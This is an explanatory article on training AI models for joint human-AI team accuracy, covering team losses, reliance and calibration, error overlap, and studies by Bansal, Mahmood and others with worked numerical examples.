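# Training AI systems to optimize joint human-AI team performance

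## What it means to train a model for the team

An AI system often helps a person make a decision rather than making it alone. A doctor checks a patient's predicted risk of readmission before sending them home, or a student talks through a physics problem with a chatbot before writing down an answer. Training for joint human-AI performance means setting a model's parameters so that the person and the model together are right as often as possible. Most developers instead train the model to be right as often as possible by itself. A model that does well on one aim usually does well on the other, but the two can differ because models make mistakes, and the team's result depends on which cases the model gets wrong and whether the person goes along with it.

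Most research on training models for team performance dates from the late 2010s or later. Methods range from changing the penalty formula used to train a small classifier to training language models in conversation with simulated users, which are programs that stand in for the person.

### The ordinary objective

The standard recipe starts with cases whose right answers somebody has already recorded, such as past loans with a note of who repaid. The model, here a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories), outputs a probability for each possible answer. A loss function converts that output into a penalty. The most common one, log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 on the right answer costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. Training then adjusts the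 parameters, over many passes through the data, to bring down the average penalty:

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log h(x_i)[y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th case, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $h(x_i)[y_i]$ is the probability that the model $h$ gives to that answer. The formula weights all $n$ cases equally and does not account for the person who will read the output, so a case the person would have got right alone counts as much as one where they would have needed help.

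In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues pointed out that training for the most accurate model implicitly assumes the model will work autonomously. They compared choosing an AI teammate to choosing a doubles tennis partner, where the top-ranked player isn't necessarily the best choice, and proposed one of the first formulas for training a model to improve the team's result.

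### One hundred cases

Suppose a person working alone faces 100 cases. Fifty are easy for people, and the person gets 90% of them right. The other fifty are hard for people, and the person gets half of them right, for a total of 45 + 25 = 70 correct.

Model A is right on 80% of both the easy and the hard cases, so it gets 80 of the 100 cases right. Model B is right on 60% of the easy cases and 90% of the hard ones, so it gets 30 + 45 = 75 right. ("Easy" means easy for people, and a model won't necessarily be more accurate on those cases.) Model A is five cases ahead on standalone accuracy, which is how often a model is right when it works without a person, so anyone training in the ordinary way would choose it.

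If the person keeps their own answers on the easy cases and takes the model's on the hard ones, the pair scores 45 + 40 = 85 with A and 45 + 45 = 90 with B. B's poor performance on easy cases does no harm, because the person doesn't use its answers there. If the person instead takes the model's answer on a random half of all cases, the pair scores midway between the person and the model, at 75 with A and 72.5 with B.

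| Correct decisions out of 100 | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 70 |
| Model alone | 80 | 75 |
| Person decides easy cases, model decides hard ones | 85 | 90 |
| Person takes the model's answer on a random half | 75 | 72.5 |

The last two rows give the team accuracy, meaning how often the final decision of person and model together is right. So which model is the better teammate depends on the person's reliance, the adoption of the model's output as one's own decision. A little algebra shows how much. Let $r_E$ be the share of easy cases on which the person adopts the model's answer, and $r_H$ the share of hard ones. Assume that within each kind of case, adoption has nothing to do with whether the model happens to be right. If the model's accuracy is $m_E$ on easy cases and $m_H$ on hard ones, the expected number of correct decisions is

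$$50\,[(1-r_E)\cdot 0.9 + r_E\,m_E] \;+\; 50\,[(1-r_H)\cdot 0.5 + r_H\,m_H].$$

Replacing A with B changes this number by $5r_H - 10r_E$, so B is the better partner only for someone who relies on the model more than twice as often on hard cases as on easy ones. Someone who takes the model's answer on 80% of the hard cases and 50% of the easy ones is right to rely on it more for the hard cases, but still loses one case in a hundred by switching to B.

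In the formula, the model's accuracy on easy cases has weight $50r_E$ and its accuracy on hard cases has weight $50r_H$. Ordinary training sets both weights at 50, as though the person adopted every answer. A team loss, a training objective that scores the team's final decision, includes reliance in the weights. This requires a reliance model, a formula or trained predictor of when a person will adopt the output, and an inaccurate one can lead to choosing B for a person who needed A.

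A third model that scored 80% on the easy cases and 90% on the hard ones would remove the need to choose between A and B. The choice arises when the model's capacity is too limited to achieve both scores. Capacity is the complexity of the patterns a model can fit, given its size, form and data.

### Who decides

Most research assumes that the model gives advice and the person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found this arrangement in more than 95% of the systems. Sometimes the law prohibits full automation, so the model may only advise. When the model only advises, the person determines the shares $r_E$ and $r_H$, which a developer can predict or try to influence but can't set. In a variant, withheld advice, the person still decides, but the model deliberately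 shows no recommendation on some cases.

With deferral, the system decides case by case whether the model or the person makes the decision. In the hundred cases, a rule that sends easy cases to the person and hard ones to the model gets 85 or 90 right, whatever the person thinks of the model. But the rule has to recognize which cases are hard for people, and somebody has to accept decisions that no person has looked at. In *Training Human-AI Teams*, Mozannar (2024) trains the classifier to complement the person when the system may defer. When the model may only advise, he builds onboarding procedures that teach the person when to trust it.

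Much current use fits neither description, because the person and the model work through many steps together before the person decides whether to adopt an answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark into tasks for paid participants, who answered them by chatting with a language model. Working alone and answering in free text, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points on average. When people used the models, the gap fell to 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and to 5 if they first tried the question themselves. Part of the reason is that people's prompts were more ambiguous than the benchmark's, which include the whole question and all its answer options. People also caught some of the models' reasoning mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes.

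Reliance is harder to define when a task has more than two possible answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) observes that the pair may then settle on an answer that neither the person nor the model proposed. It is also debatable how long to measure team performance, since a score that covers only the assisted task misses later effects on the person. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Assistance raised scores while it lasted, but people who lost access after about ten minutes then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

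### Reliance and calibration

People can rely on the model too much, taking its answer where their own was better, or too little, ignoring it where it would have helped. How well they judge when to rely on it seems to depend on how good they are at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experimental design that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the model's accuracy (73%) the same across tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to take its answer every time. On classifying bird images, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. The reviewers guess that people who know the task also know when to overrule the model. If so, the row of the table with the random half would describe novices better than experts.

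The obvious way to help the person decide when to rely on the model is to show a confidence score. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence level. Model A would be calibrated if it attached 80% to everything. Model B would be calibrated if it attached 60% to the easy cases and 90% to the hard ones, and the person could use those scores to decide when to rely on it. But B would also be calibrated if it attached 75% to all hundred cases, since it is right on 75 of them, and then the scores wouldn't show that it is weaker on the easy cases. Calibration doesn't guarantee that scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and a person choosing case by case needs both properties.

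People act on confidence scores. In the experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021), 90 of the participants whose comments were analysed mentioned the score. Of those, 27% described an explicit cut-off, mostly between 80% and 100%, below which they distrusted the model. How well such a cut-off works depends on how accurate the score is. The model's raw scores in the review tasks were badly calibrated, so the researchers had to rescale them before showing them to anyone.

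### Error overlap

Complementarity means that the team does better than the person alone and better than the model alone. Whether it is possible depends on error overlap, the extent to which person and model are wrong on the same cases. Accuracy figures don't determine this overlap. A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it. If the mistakes of the person and model A coincide as far as the percentages allow, both are wrong on 15 of the hundred cases and the perfect chooser gets 85 right. If the mistakes are independent within each kind of case, both are wrong on only 6 and the perfect chooser gets 94. For model B the corresponding scores are 90 and 95.5. So when the mistakes coincide that closely, no team can beat the 85 and 90 that the sensible division of labour achieves in the table. Going higher takes a model that is right on particular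 cases where the person is wrong, and a person who can recognise those cases.

Bansal and colleagues designed their study around this room for improvement. They recruited 1,626 people and chose test questions on which the model was about as accurate as unassisted people. When judging whether beer reviews were positive, people alone were 82% accurate, the model 84%, and people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence 89%. The same kind of help improved on unassisted people by 20.1% in relative terms on law-school admission questions, but by 2.2% on Amazon book reviews. The researchers attributed the small gain on book reviews to the model's mistakes correlating much more strongly with people's there. They considered the ideal team to be one with "minimally overlapping mistakes" and suggested optimizing for that directly during training.

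In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger measurement, based on judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive model outputs and unsafe plans. Panels of three people, voting without assistance, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The panel was right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so always choosing the correct source when they disagreed would have given 78.0%. The researchers had deliberately selected tasks on which models still make mistakes, which left more room for improvement than an average task would. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence signal and pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

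The same study shows that the overlap between people's errors and the model's can change. When people saw three candidate answers from the model with short reasons, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items the model got wrong alone, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so their mistakes overlapped more with the model's. Shi and colleagues treat this as a comparison of conditions, not as proof of cause, though it is what one would expect if people relied on the suggestions.

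*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether prompts could make language models think differently from people on forecasting tasks, where the errors of people and models were positively correlated. The prompts told the model to correct for human errors, to argue against the human view, or to draw on other information. The correlation turned negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt strategy and task, which is some reason to try training models to think differently from people instead.

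People and AI systems often make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, modelled a person who adds the AI's evidence to their own without noticing that some of it is the same. If both rely on the same textbook derivation, the person counts it twice and becomes more confident in the answer without any new support for it. In the researchers' model, a person who misses the overlap completely but otherwise gives the AI full weight can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable, once the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. The researchers conclude that developers can raise team accuracy by training an AI to supply evidence the person lacks, even if the AI's own accuracy doesn't change.

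### Compared with what?

A reported gain can mean three different things, depending on the baseline. Comparing the team with the person alone shows whether the model helps at all. Comparing the team with the model alone shows whether the person adds anything to accuracy. Comparing the team with the same person assisted by an ordinarily trained model isolates the effect of the training method. Bansal and colleagues made this last comparison, testing their team-trained classifiers against the same classifiers trained on log-loss.

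Comparing a team's score with different baselines can lead to different conclusions. A person who adopts model B's answer on a random half of the cases gets 72.5. That beats the 70 they would get alone, so a study that made only that comparison would report a success. But it is lower than the 75 that B gets alone, the 80 that A gets alone, and the 75 that the same person would get by using A the same way. If the person relies on B only for the hard cases, they get 90, which beats all of these scores, but only the 5-case gain over the 85 they would get by relying on A for those cases can be credited to the training.

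In published experiments, human-AI teams have on average done better than the person alone but worse than the better member alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results and found that people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone but 0.23 below the better of the two alone. For generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) puts the figures at 0.53 above and 0.35 below. A reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025; version of August 2026), suggests that the earlier average was partly a product of how researchers ran the experiments, since only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answer after each case. Teams tended to outperform the better member in studies that combined such feedback with explanations of the model's output (by 0.3, with an interval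 that includes zero), but did clearly worse than the better member in studies with explanations and no feedback (by 0.31).

None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about those ten may explain the difference. The beer-review experiment only partly fits the pattern. Its participants got feedback after every review and beat both the model and unassisted people, but adding explanations to a plain confidence score didn't improve their results.

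## Training on the team's expected utility

A team loss needs a reliance model, and the simplest useful one lets the person either accept the AI's recommendation or ignore it and solve the case alone. Bansal and colleagues built their 2020 formula on this choice, and it is still the clearest worked example of how to include a person in a loss function. But in the paper's own results on real data, training on the formula usually raised the formula's value while lowering the payoff the team would have collected.

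### When a rational person accepts

The team's utility is 1 for a right final decision and $-\beta$ for a wrong one, where $\beta$ is at least 1. If the human solves the case alone, the utility drops by $\lambda$ for time and effort, whatever the outcome.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | $1$ | $-\beta$ |
| Person solves alone | $1-\lambda$ | $-\beta-\lambda$ |

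The person is right with probability $a$ on any case they solve. When the model attaches confidence $q$ to its recommendation, the person takes $q$ to be the true chance that the recommendation is right. Accepting is then worth $q - (1-q)\beta$ on average, and solving is worth $a - (1-a)\beta - \lambda$. A rational person accepts when the first is at least as large as the second:

$$(1+\beta)q-\beta \;\ge\; (1+\beta)a-\beta-\lambda \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q \;\ge\; c = a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

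Suppose the person is right 90% of the time, solving the task lowers utility by 0.2 and a mistake lowers it by 3. The threshold $c$ is 0.9 − 0.2/4 = 0.85. At that confidence, accepting gives an expected utility of 4 × 0.85 − 3 = 0.4, and solving gives 4 × 0.9 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.4. So the person will accept a recommendation slightly less reliable than their own judgement, because it saves work. If a mistake lowered utility by 9 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 0.88, because the saved work would matter less relative to the risk of a mistake.

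Compared with solving alone, accepting a right recommendation gains $(1+\beta)(1-c)$ and accepting a wrong one loses $(1+\beta)c$. The factor $(1+\beta)$ doesn't affect which model is best, so the person's skill and effort and the penalty for errors affect training only through $c$.

### The loss and its flat stretch

For a case $x$ with correct answer $y$, the expected team utility is

$$\psi(x,y)=\begin{cases}(1+\beta)\,h(x)[y]-\beta & \text{if the model's confidence is at least } c\\(1+\beta)\,a-\beta-\lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

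The first line applies when the person accepts the model's recommendation. It uses $h(x)[y]$, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, as a stand-in for the chance that the recommendation is right. The second line, which doesn't depend on the model, applies when the person solves the case. Training minimizes $-\psi$.

In their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues set $a=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, which describes a person who never errs but loses half the value of a right answer on each case they solve. The person alone therefore has a utility of 0.5 per case, and the threshold is 0.75. With two possible answers, the team's utility depends on the probability the model gives the correct one. From 0.75 to 1, the utility rises linearly from 0.5 to 1. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the model is unsure and the person takes over, so the utility stays at 0.5. Below 0.25, the person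 accepts the model's confident wrong answer, so the utility drops abruptly to −0.5 and reaches −1 when the probability is zero.

Gradient descent nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, but on the flat middle piece the loss doesn't change in any direction. A newly initialized classifier gives most cases probabilities near one half, which puts nearly all of them on that piece. When Bansal and colleagues tried training from scratch, the loss didn't move, so they started instead from a classifier that had already converged on log-loss. This put many cases on a slope from the outset. Even then, a case in the middle doesn't affect the parameters, and its prediction changes only when other cases change them. Log-loss, by contrast, is steepest where the model does worst.

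### What retraining changed

Bansal and colleagues ran their experiments on six datasets. Two were synthetic: Scenario1, which they designed to illustrate their argument, and Moons, a standard dataset of two interlocking crescents. The other four contained real records of 1,000 German credit applicants, 9,861 credit-risk cases from the scoring company FICO, 6,172 criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended, and 21,139 hospital patients from the MIMIC-3 database, 13% of whom died. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary between the two answers, and a small neural network with two hidden layers. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

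They scored every model in two ways. Expected utility is the average of $\psi$. What they call empirical utility takes the actual outcomes and adds up the payoffs in the table above: with these settings, 1 for an accepted recommendation that is right, −1 for one that is wrong, and 0.5 for a case the person solves. "Counted utility" is a plainer name for it. The results for the linear models were:

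| Dataset | Expected utility, ordinary → retrained | Counted utility, ordinary → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Moons | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| MIMIC | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| German credit | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Recidivism | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

(The paper's running text gives 0.606 for the retrained Scenario1 model, but its tables of results imply 0.626.)

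With the neural networks included, expected utility rose in 10 of 12 settings and standalone accuracy fell in 11. Counted utility fell in 9 settings, including all 8 that used real records, and rose in 3, all of which used synthetic data.

The idea works as intended in Scenario1. The most accurate straight boundary runs close to a large group of cases that it classifies correctly but without much confidence, so the person has to solve them. Tilting the boundary away from that group lets the person accept those recommendations. It also misclassifies another group, which does little harm if the person is solving those cases anyway. The models retrained on MIMIC, Moons and German credit changed similarly, making more high-confidence predictions and becoming less accurate where confidence was low.

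### Why the two utilities disagree

Bansal and colleagues first suspected that training had got stuck before finding the best classifier. To check, they cut each dataset down to two features and tried linear classifiers exhaustively. The classifier with the best expected utility beat the ordinary one on expected utility on all six datasets but had lower counted utility on five, so stuck training could not explain the disagreement. When they searched for the best counted utility directly, they found better classifiers on four of the six datasets, though the gains on real data were at most 0.007. They attributed the disagreement to a known problem in machine learning, that improving a loss does not always improve the metric people care about.

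The formula can score calibrated confidence below both underconfidence and overconfidence. Take a group of cases on which the model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence. The threshold is 0.75, so the person accepts, and the team's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per case. But $\psi$ is 0.6 on the cases where the model is right and −0.6 where it is wrong, which averages 0.36. If the model reports 74% instead, the person works alone and the score rises to 0.5, even though the team's actual utility falls. If it reports 100%, the score rises to 0.6.

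A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't improve their expected score by misreporting their true probability. The logarithmic and squared-error scores are proper. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives the stated probability of the true outcome as its example of a score that isn't, and on accepted cases $\psi$ is just that probability, rescaled. Bansal and colleagues write that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence, but $\psi$ rewards misstated probabilities, although it has a gradient. Counted utility is proper. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) states that the payoff of someone who responds as well as possible to a stated probability always forms a proper score, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) treats this as long established, citing Leonard Savage's 1971 work. However, counted utility changes in steps and has no gradient.

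On MIMIC, a rule that always predicted survival with complete certainty would score about 0.74 on either measure, because 87% of the patients lived. That beats the expected utility of the ordinary linear model (0.694) and the ordinary neural network (0.719), although both models score about 0.80 in counted payoffs. A model can therefore raise its expected utility substantially by stating higher confidence. The retrained linear model's two utilities are nearly equal, at 0.760 and 0.765, as they would be if it stated near-certainty on almost everything the person accepted.

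On FICO and recidivism, the same distortion worked in the opposite direction. The ordinary linear models had expected utilities of 0.487 and 0.485, just under the person's 0.5. Retraining produced models that were always uncertain, so the person solved every case and the team earned 0.5. The gains of 0.013 and 0.015 came entirely from no longer using the model's advice. Bansal and colleagues read this as a warning that some settings may be better off without AI advice. Their counted payoffs don't support that conclusion here, though it may be true in general. With the ordinary models, the team earned 0.575 and 0.520, more than the person earned alone, so retraining removed advice that was helping.

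The outcome also depends on how accurate the person is. With $a$ lowered to 0.8, the person's expected utility alone is only 0.1, and retraining on FICO no longer produced a model that was always uncertain. Instead, it improved the recommendations the person would accept, and expected utility rose by 0.133. Raising the penalty for mistakes, $\beta$, mostly shrank the gains. As $\beta$ rose from 1 to 5, the gain on MIMIC fell from 0.066 to zero, although the gain on German credit grew.

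### How real people differ from the person in the formula

These experiments had no human participants. Bansal and colleagues call human studies an important next step and list several ways real users will differ from the users they modeled.

Later researchers have attacked the assumption of rationality most. People do seem to use something like a cut-off, but they often apply it to their own confidence instead of the model's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) followed teams in a question-answering tournament who could call on AI systems. When players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. Social pressure can also move the cut-off. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers whose employers can see and penalize their reliance on AI reject advice that would have made them more accurate.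 The accept-or-solve formula could count such a penalty against accepting, which raises $c$, but a developer would have to know about it.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, simulated what happens when the person isn't rational. Their algorithm, TeamRules, replaces the threshold with an estimated chance that the person accepts advice on this kind of case. On the FICO data, with no penalty for effort, a simulated person who always knew when to listen made errors on 11.1% of cases with TeamRules and 10.0% with rules trained only for accuracy. A person who listened mostly at the right times made 21.1% errors with TeamRules, 24.1% with the accuracy-only rules, and 22.9% unaided. For a person who listened only where they were already right, the accuracy-only rules raised errors from 22.0% to 41.2%, while TeamRules gave no advice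 and so left errors unchanged. These simulations gave TeamRules perfect knowledge of each person's habits, which no developer will have.

A deeper objection concerns the cases the person solves alone, where the model's mistakes don't affect the formula because the person ignores its advice. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, call Bansal's rationality assumption strong and propose that people lose trust when a model contradicts them on cases where they feel sure. They assume that the chance of a person accepting advice on an unsure case equals the share of sure cases on which the person and the model agree. If that is roughly right, a model that gives up accuracy on the cases the person solves alone may make the person less likely to rely on it for the rest. Their own training method is based on observed human confidence.

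The formula also assumes that a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem from scratch. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers choose how much effort to spend on checking, and more effort catches more errors. The employer has different stakes from the worker, so it is unclear whose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ the training should use. A person who can only accept or start over can't combine the AI's evidence with their own. In the model by Kong and colleagues, someone who weighs both sources perfectly is always at least as accurate as the better source alone, but choosing between two finished answers doesn't guarantee this.

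The assumption of uniform skill fails in the hundred cases from the previous section, where the person is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. With $\lambda=0.2$ and $\beta=3$, the threshold should be 0.85 for easy cases and 0.45 for hard ones, but a single $a$ of 0.7 sets it at 0.65 for every case. If the model's calibrated confidence on a hard case is 60%, the person solves the case under this threshold, for an average payoff of −1.2. Accepting the model's answer would average −0.6.

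Letting the person's confidence vary creates a further problem, even if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that in some situations a person who sensibly trusts higher confidence more can never reach the best decisions. The model's confidence is right on average across all the views the person might hold, but among cases where the person holds one particular view, higher model confidence can go with a lower chance of being right. Their later paper, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a hidden one, and then saw a calibrated AI estimate. The researchers biased which cards players saw to control how well the AI's confidence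 fitted the players' own. When the first guess was poor, players in the better-fitting groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

The assumption that people trust the AI's confidence may not hold. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier sets of user studies in which better-calibrated scores didn't lead to better decisions. People may also discount confidence in some judgments more than in others. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured the gap between people's ratings and those of AIs that classified statements as truthful or deceptive. When the more accurate AI was very confident, the gap averaged 15 points for statements it judged truthful and 26 for those it judged deceptive. The expected-utility loss also rewards overstated confidence, and a person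 who notices this has good reason to stop believing the scores.

### Repairing the loss

Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this with a loss that equals log-loss where the person accepts the AI's recommendation and remains flat elsewhere. The change restores the incentive to report honest confidence in accepted cases, but it improved counted utility only marginally at best.

Flat regions of the loss don't stop a search that doesn't use gradients, such as the one in TeamRules. It adds or removes one if-then rule at a time, keeps changes that lower the team loss, and occasionally keeps a worse set of rules to explore. This suits short lists of rules but would be impractical for a large neural network.

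Another approach makes the choice between person and model gradual during training. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) lets the decision to consult the person take any value between 0 and 1. The direct version was often unstable, and a loss that combined the terms differently trained more smoothly. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) gives the model an extra output for handing the case to the person, and its smooth loss falls when that output rises on a case the person gets right. Both methods are for deferral, where the system decides who handles each case. When the system gives advice instead, the person decides whether to rely on it, and a developer can only guess when they will.

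Developers of language models now face the same payoff in another form. A common reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty $k$ for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of $k/(1+k)$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this fixes one threshold, so the model generally has to be trained again if how harmful errors are changes. The reward can also produce the FICO result. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model that was right on 70% of the numerical problems it answered was trained with different penalties. When the penalty set the threshold at 75%, the model's accuracy passed it within 40 training steps, and the model continued to answer 94% of problems. When the threshold was 90%, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in another, and the model had stopped answering by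 step 80 in both.

The most promising repair drops the single threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the payoff over many possible users. Relative to solving alone, and ignoring scale, a user with threshold $t$ gains $1-t$ by accepting a right answer and loses $t$ by accepting a wrong one. If the model states confidence $p$, only users with $t$ below $p$ accept. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives

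$$\int_0^p(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac12\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]\ \text{if right},\qquad -\int_0^p t\,dt=-\tfrac12\,p^2\ \text{if wrong.}$$

This is the squared-error score plus a bonus for being right. It has a slope almost everywhere, and a model whose true chance of being right is $q$ does best by reporting $p=q$. This fixes both faults, but the training no longer targets a particular user. Putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 gives a reward much like log-loss, so ordinary training already resembles team training for users the developer knows nothing about. For a known user, a developer could put more weight on thresholds around the user's estimated $c$. The score would remain proper and keep some slope everywhere, and if the estimate was somewhat off, the model would still have learned something useful about the neighbouring thresholds.

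## Training hardest on the cases where people are unsure

The accept-or-solve formula depends on the model's confidence but not on how sure the person is of their own answer in each case. In earlier experiments, people took advice more often when they were unsure. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) used that finding to design a training method in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. They kept ordinary log-loss and changed how much each training case counts.

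### From a threshold to a weight

In the reliance model of Mahmood and colleagues, a person keeps their own answer on case $i$ if their confidence in it, $C_i$, is above a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise adopts the AI's. The team's loss is therefore the person's loss on the cases where they are sure plus the AI's loss on the rest. Training can't change the person's part, so a developer who knows $\tau$ should leave out the sure cases and count all the others equally. *Give Weight to Human Reactions* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2023), a workshop version of the same method, showed that this weighting is optimal.

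Usually the developer doesn't know $\tau$, which differs between people and may change over time. Suppose it is a random draw, and let $F(c)$ be the probability that it falls below $c$. The person then keeps their own answer on case $i$ with probability $F(C_i)$ and adopts the model's with probability $1-F(C_i)$. Writing $\ell$ for the loss, $p_i$ for the person's answer and $m(x_i)$ for the model's, the expected team loss is

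$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[F(C_i)\,\ell(p_i,y_i)+\big(1-F(C_i)\big)\,\ell(m(x_i),y_i)\Big].$$

The model appears only in the second term. Minimizing the team loss therefore means minimizing the model's ordinary loss with each case multiplied by

$$w_i = 1-F(C_i).$$

If $\tau$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then $F(C_i)=C_i$ and the weight is $1-C_i$. A case where the person is 50% confident counts five times as much as one where they are 90% confident. With only two possible answers, confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. If $\tau$ is uniform on that range, the weight is $2(1-C_i)$, which trains the same model because it only doubles every weight.

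These weights are the reliance shares from the hundred cases in the first section. Suppose the person there is 90% confident on the easy cases and 50% confident on the hard ones, and $\tau$ is uniform. They then adopt the model's answer on 10% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. The team gets 77 cases right with model A and 78.5 with model B, so it does better with B even though B is less accurate on its own.

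The weighting also avoids two problems with the expected-utility loss, which is flat over part of its range and rewards misstated confidence. Because the weight depends on the person and the case but not on the model's output, weighted log-loss has a nonzero slope wherever the weight is above zero, and true probabilities still score best. Amin, Lu and Yin attribute the earlier formula's poor counted payoffs to its strong assumptions about people. But Bansal and colleagues used the same assumptions when they counted those payoffs, so the shape of the loss is the more likely cause.

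The derivation doesn't require a threshold either; it uses only the probability that the model's answer becomes the final one. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) describes users as a mixture of distinct types of advice-taker, and its approach predicted people's decisions better than the baseline methods did. A developer could average the types' adoption probabilities on each case and use the result as the weight. The derivation fails only if adoption depends on how the model behaves.

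### Why confidence and not accuracy

The reason to put more weight on cases where people are unsure than on cases they get wrong is that unsure people are more likely to take the AI's advice. Someone who is right but unsure may well replace a good answer with a bad recommendation. Accurate advice doesn't help someone who is wrong and certain, because they won't take it.

Mahmood and colleagues compared the two weightings in a simulation with 100,000 invented college applicants. Test scores predicted admission better than grades for the three quarters of applicants in a privileged group, and grades predicted it better for the rest. The simulated person judged 90% of the privileged applicants correctly and 60% of the others. Weighting by confidence led to better team performance than weighting by accuracy, especially when the person's confidence was badly calibrated. It also beat ordinary training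 at every level of calibration they tried.

The researchers also simulated five different distributions $F$ of the threshold. Weights derived from the true distribution gave the largest gain each time. Weights derived from the wrong one still beat ordinary training in most cases, except when the true thresholds clustered at the two extremes. The simple $1-C$ did well enough that the researchers used it from then on. Their gains were largest when the standard model had the same strengths as the person. When it was already strong where the person was weak, weighting produced nearly the same model.

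### Estimating confidence for thousands of images

For a test with real people, Mahmood and colleagues built a dataset called WoofNette from ten classes in the ImageNet photo collection. Churches, garbage trucks, gas pumps, golf balls and parachutes are easy to recognise. The other five classes are dog breeds that most people confuse, such as Australian and Border terriers. The dataset has 9,446 training images and 4,054 test images.

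The weights require a confidence value for every training image. In a pilot study, 206 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk classified images from a set of 500 without AI help, producing 4,644 labels, or about nine per image. The researchers used the share of people who gave an image its most common label as a proxy for confidence. They then trained a neural network to predict that share from the image and gave each training image the weight $1-\hat C_i$, where $\hat C_i$ is the network's prediction.

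Agreement among people is only a rough measure of how sure they are. People can share a wrong first guess, as the researchers note, and can give the same label without feeling sure of it. Agreement also describes a group, not the person who will use the model. A dog breeder using WoofNette would get a model trained hardest on terriers they could already tell apart.

### The experiment with real people

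The researchers trained two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, one with ordinary log-loss and one with the weighted loss. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the two models. Each person classified 18 images, drawn from a set of 300, and saw the model's recommendation for each. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 130 participants and 2,340 classifications.

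| Images | People alone (pilot) | Standard model alone | Weighted model alone | Team with standard model | Team with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| Predicted confidence above the median | 72% | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| Predicted confidence below the median | 47% | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |

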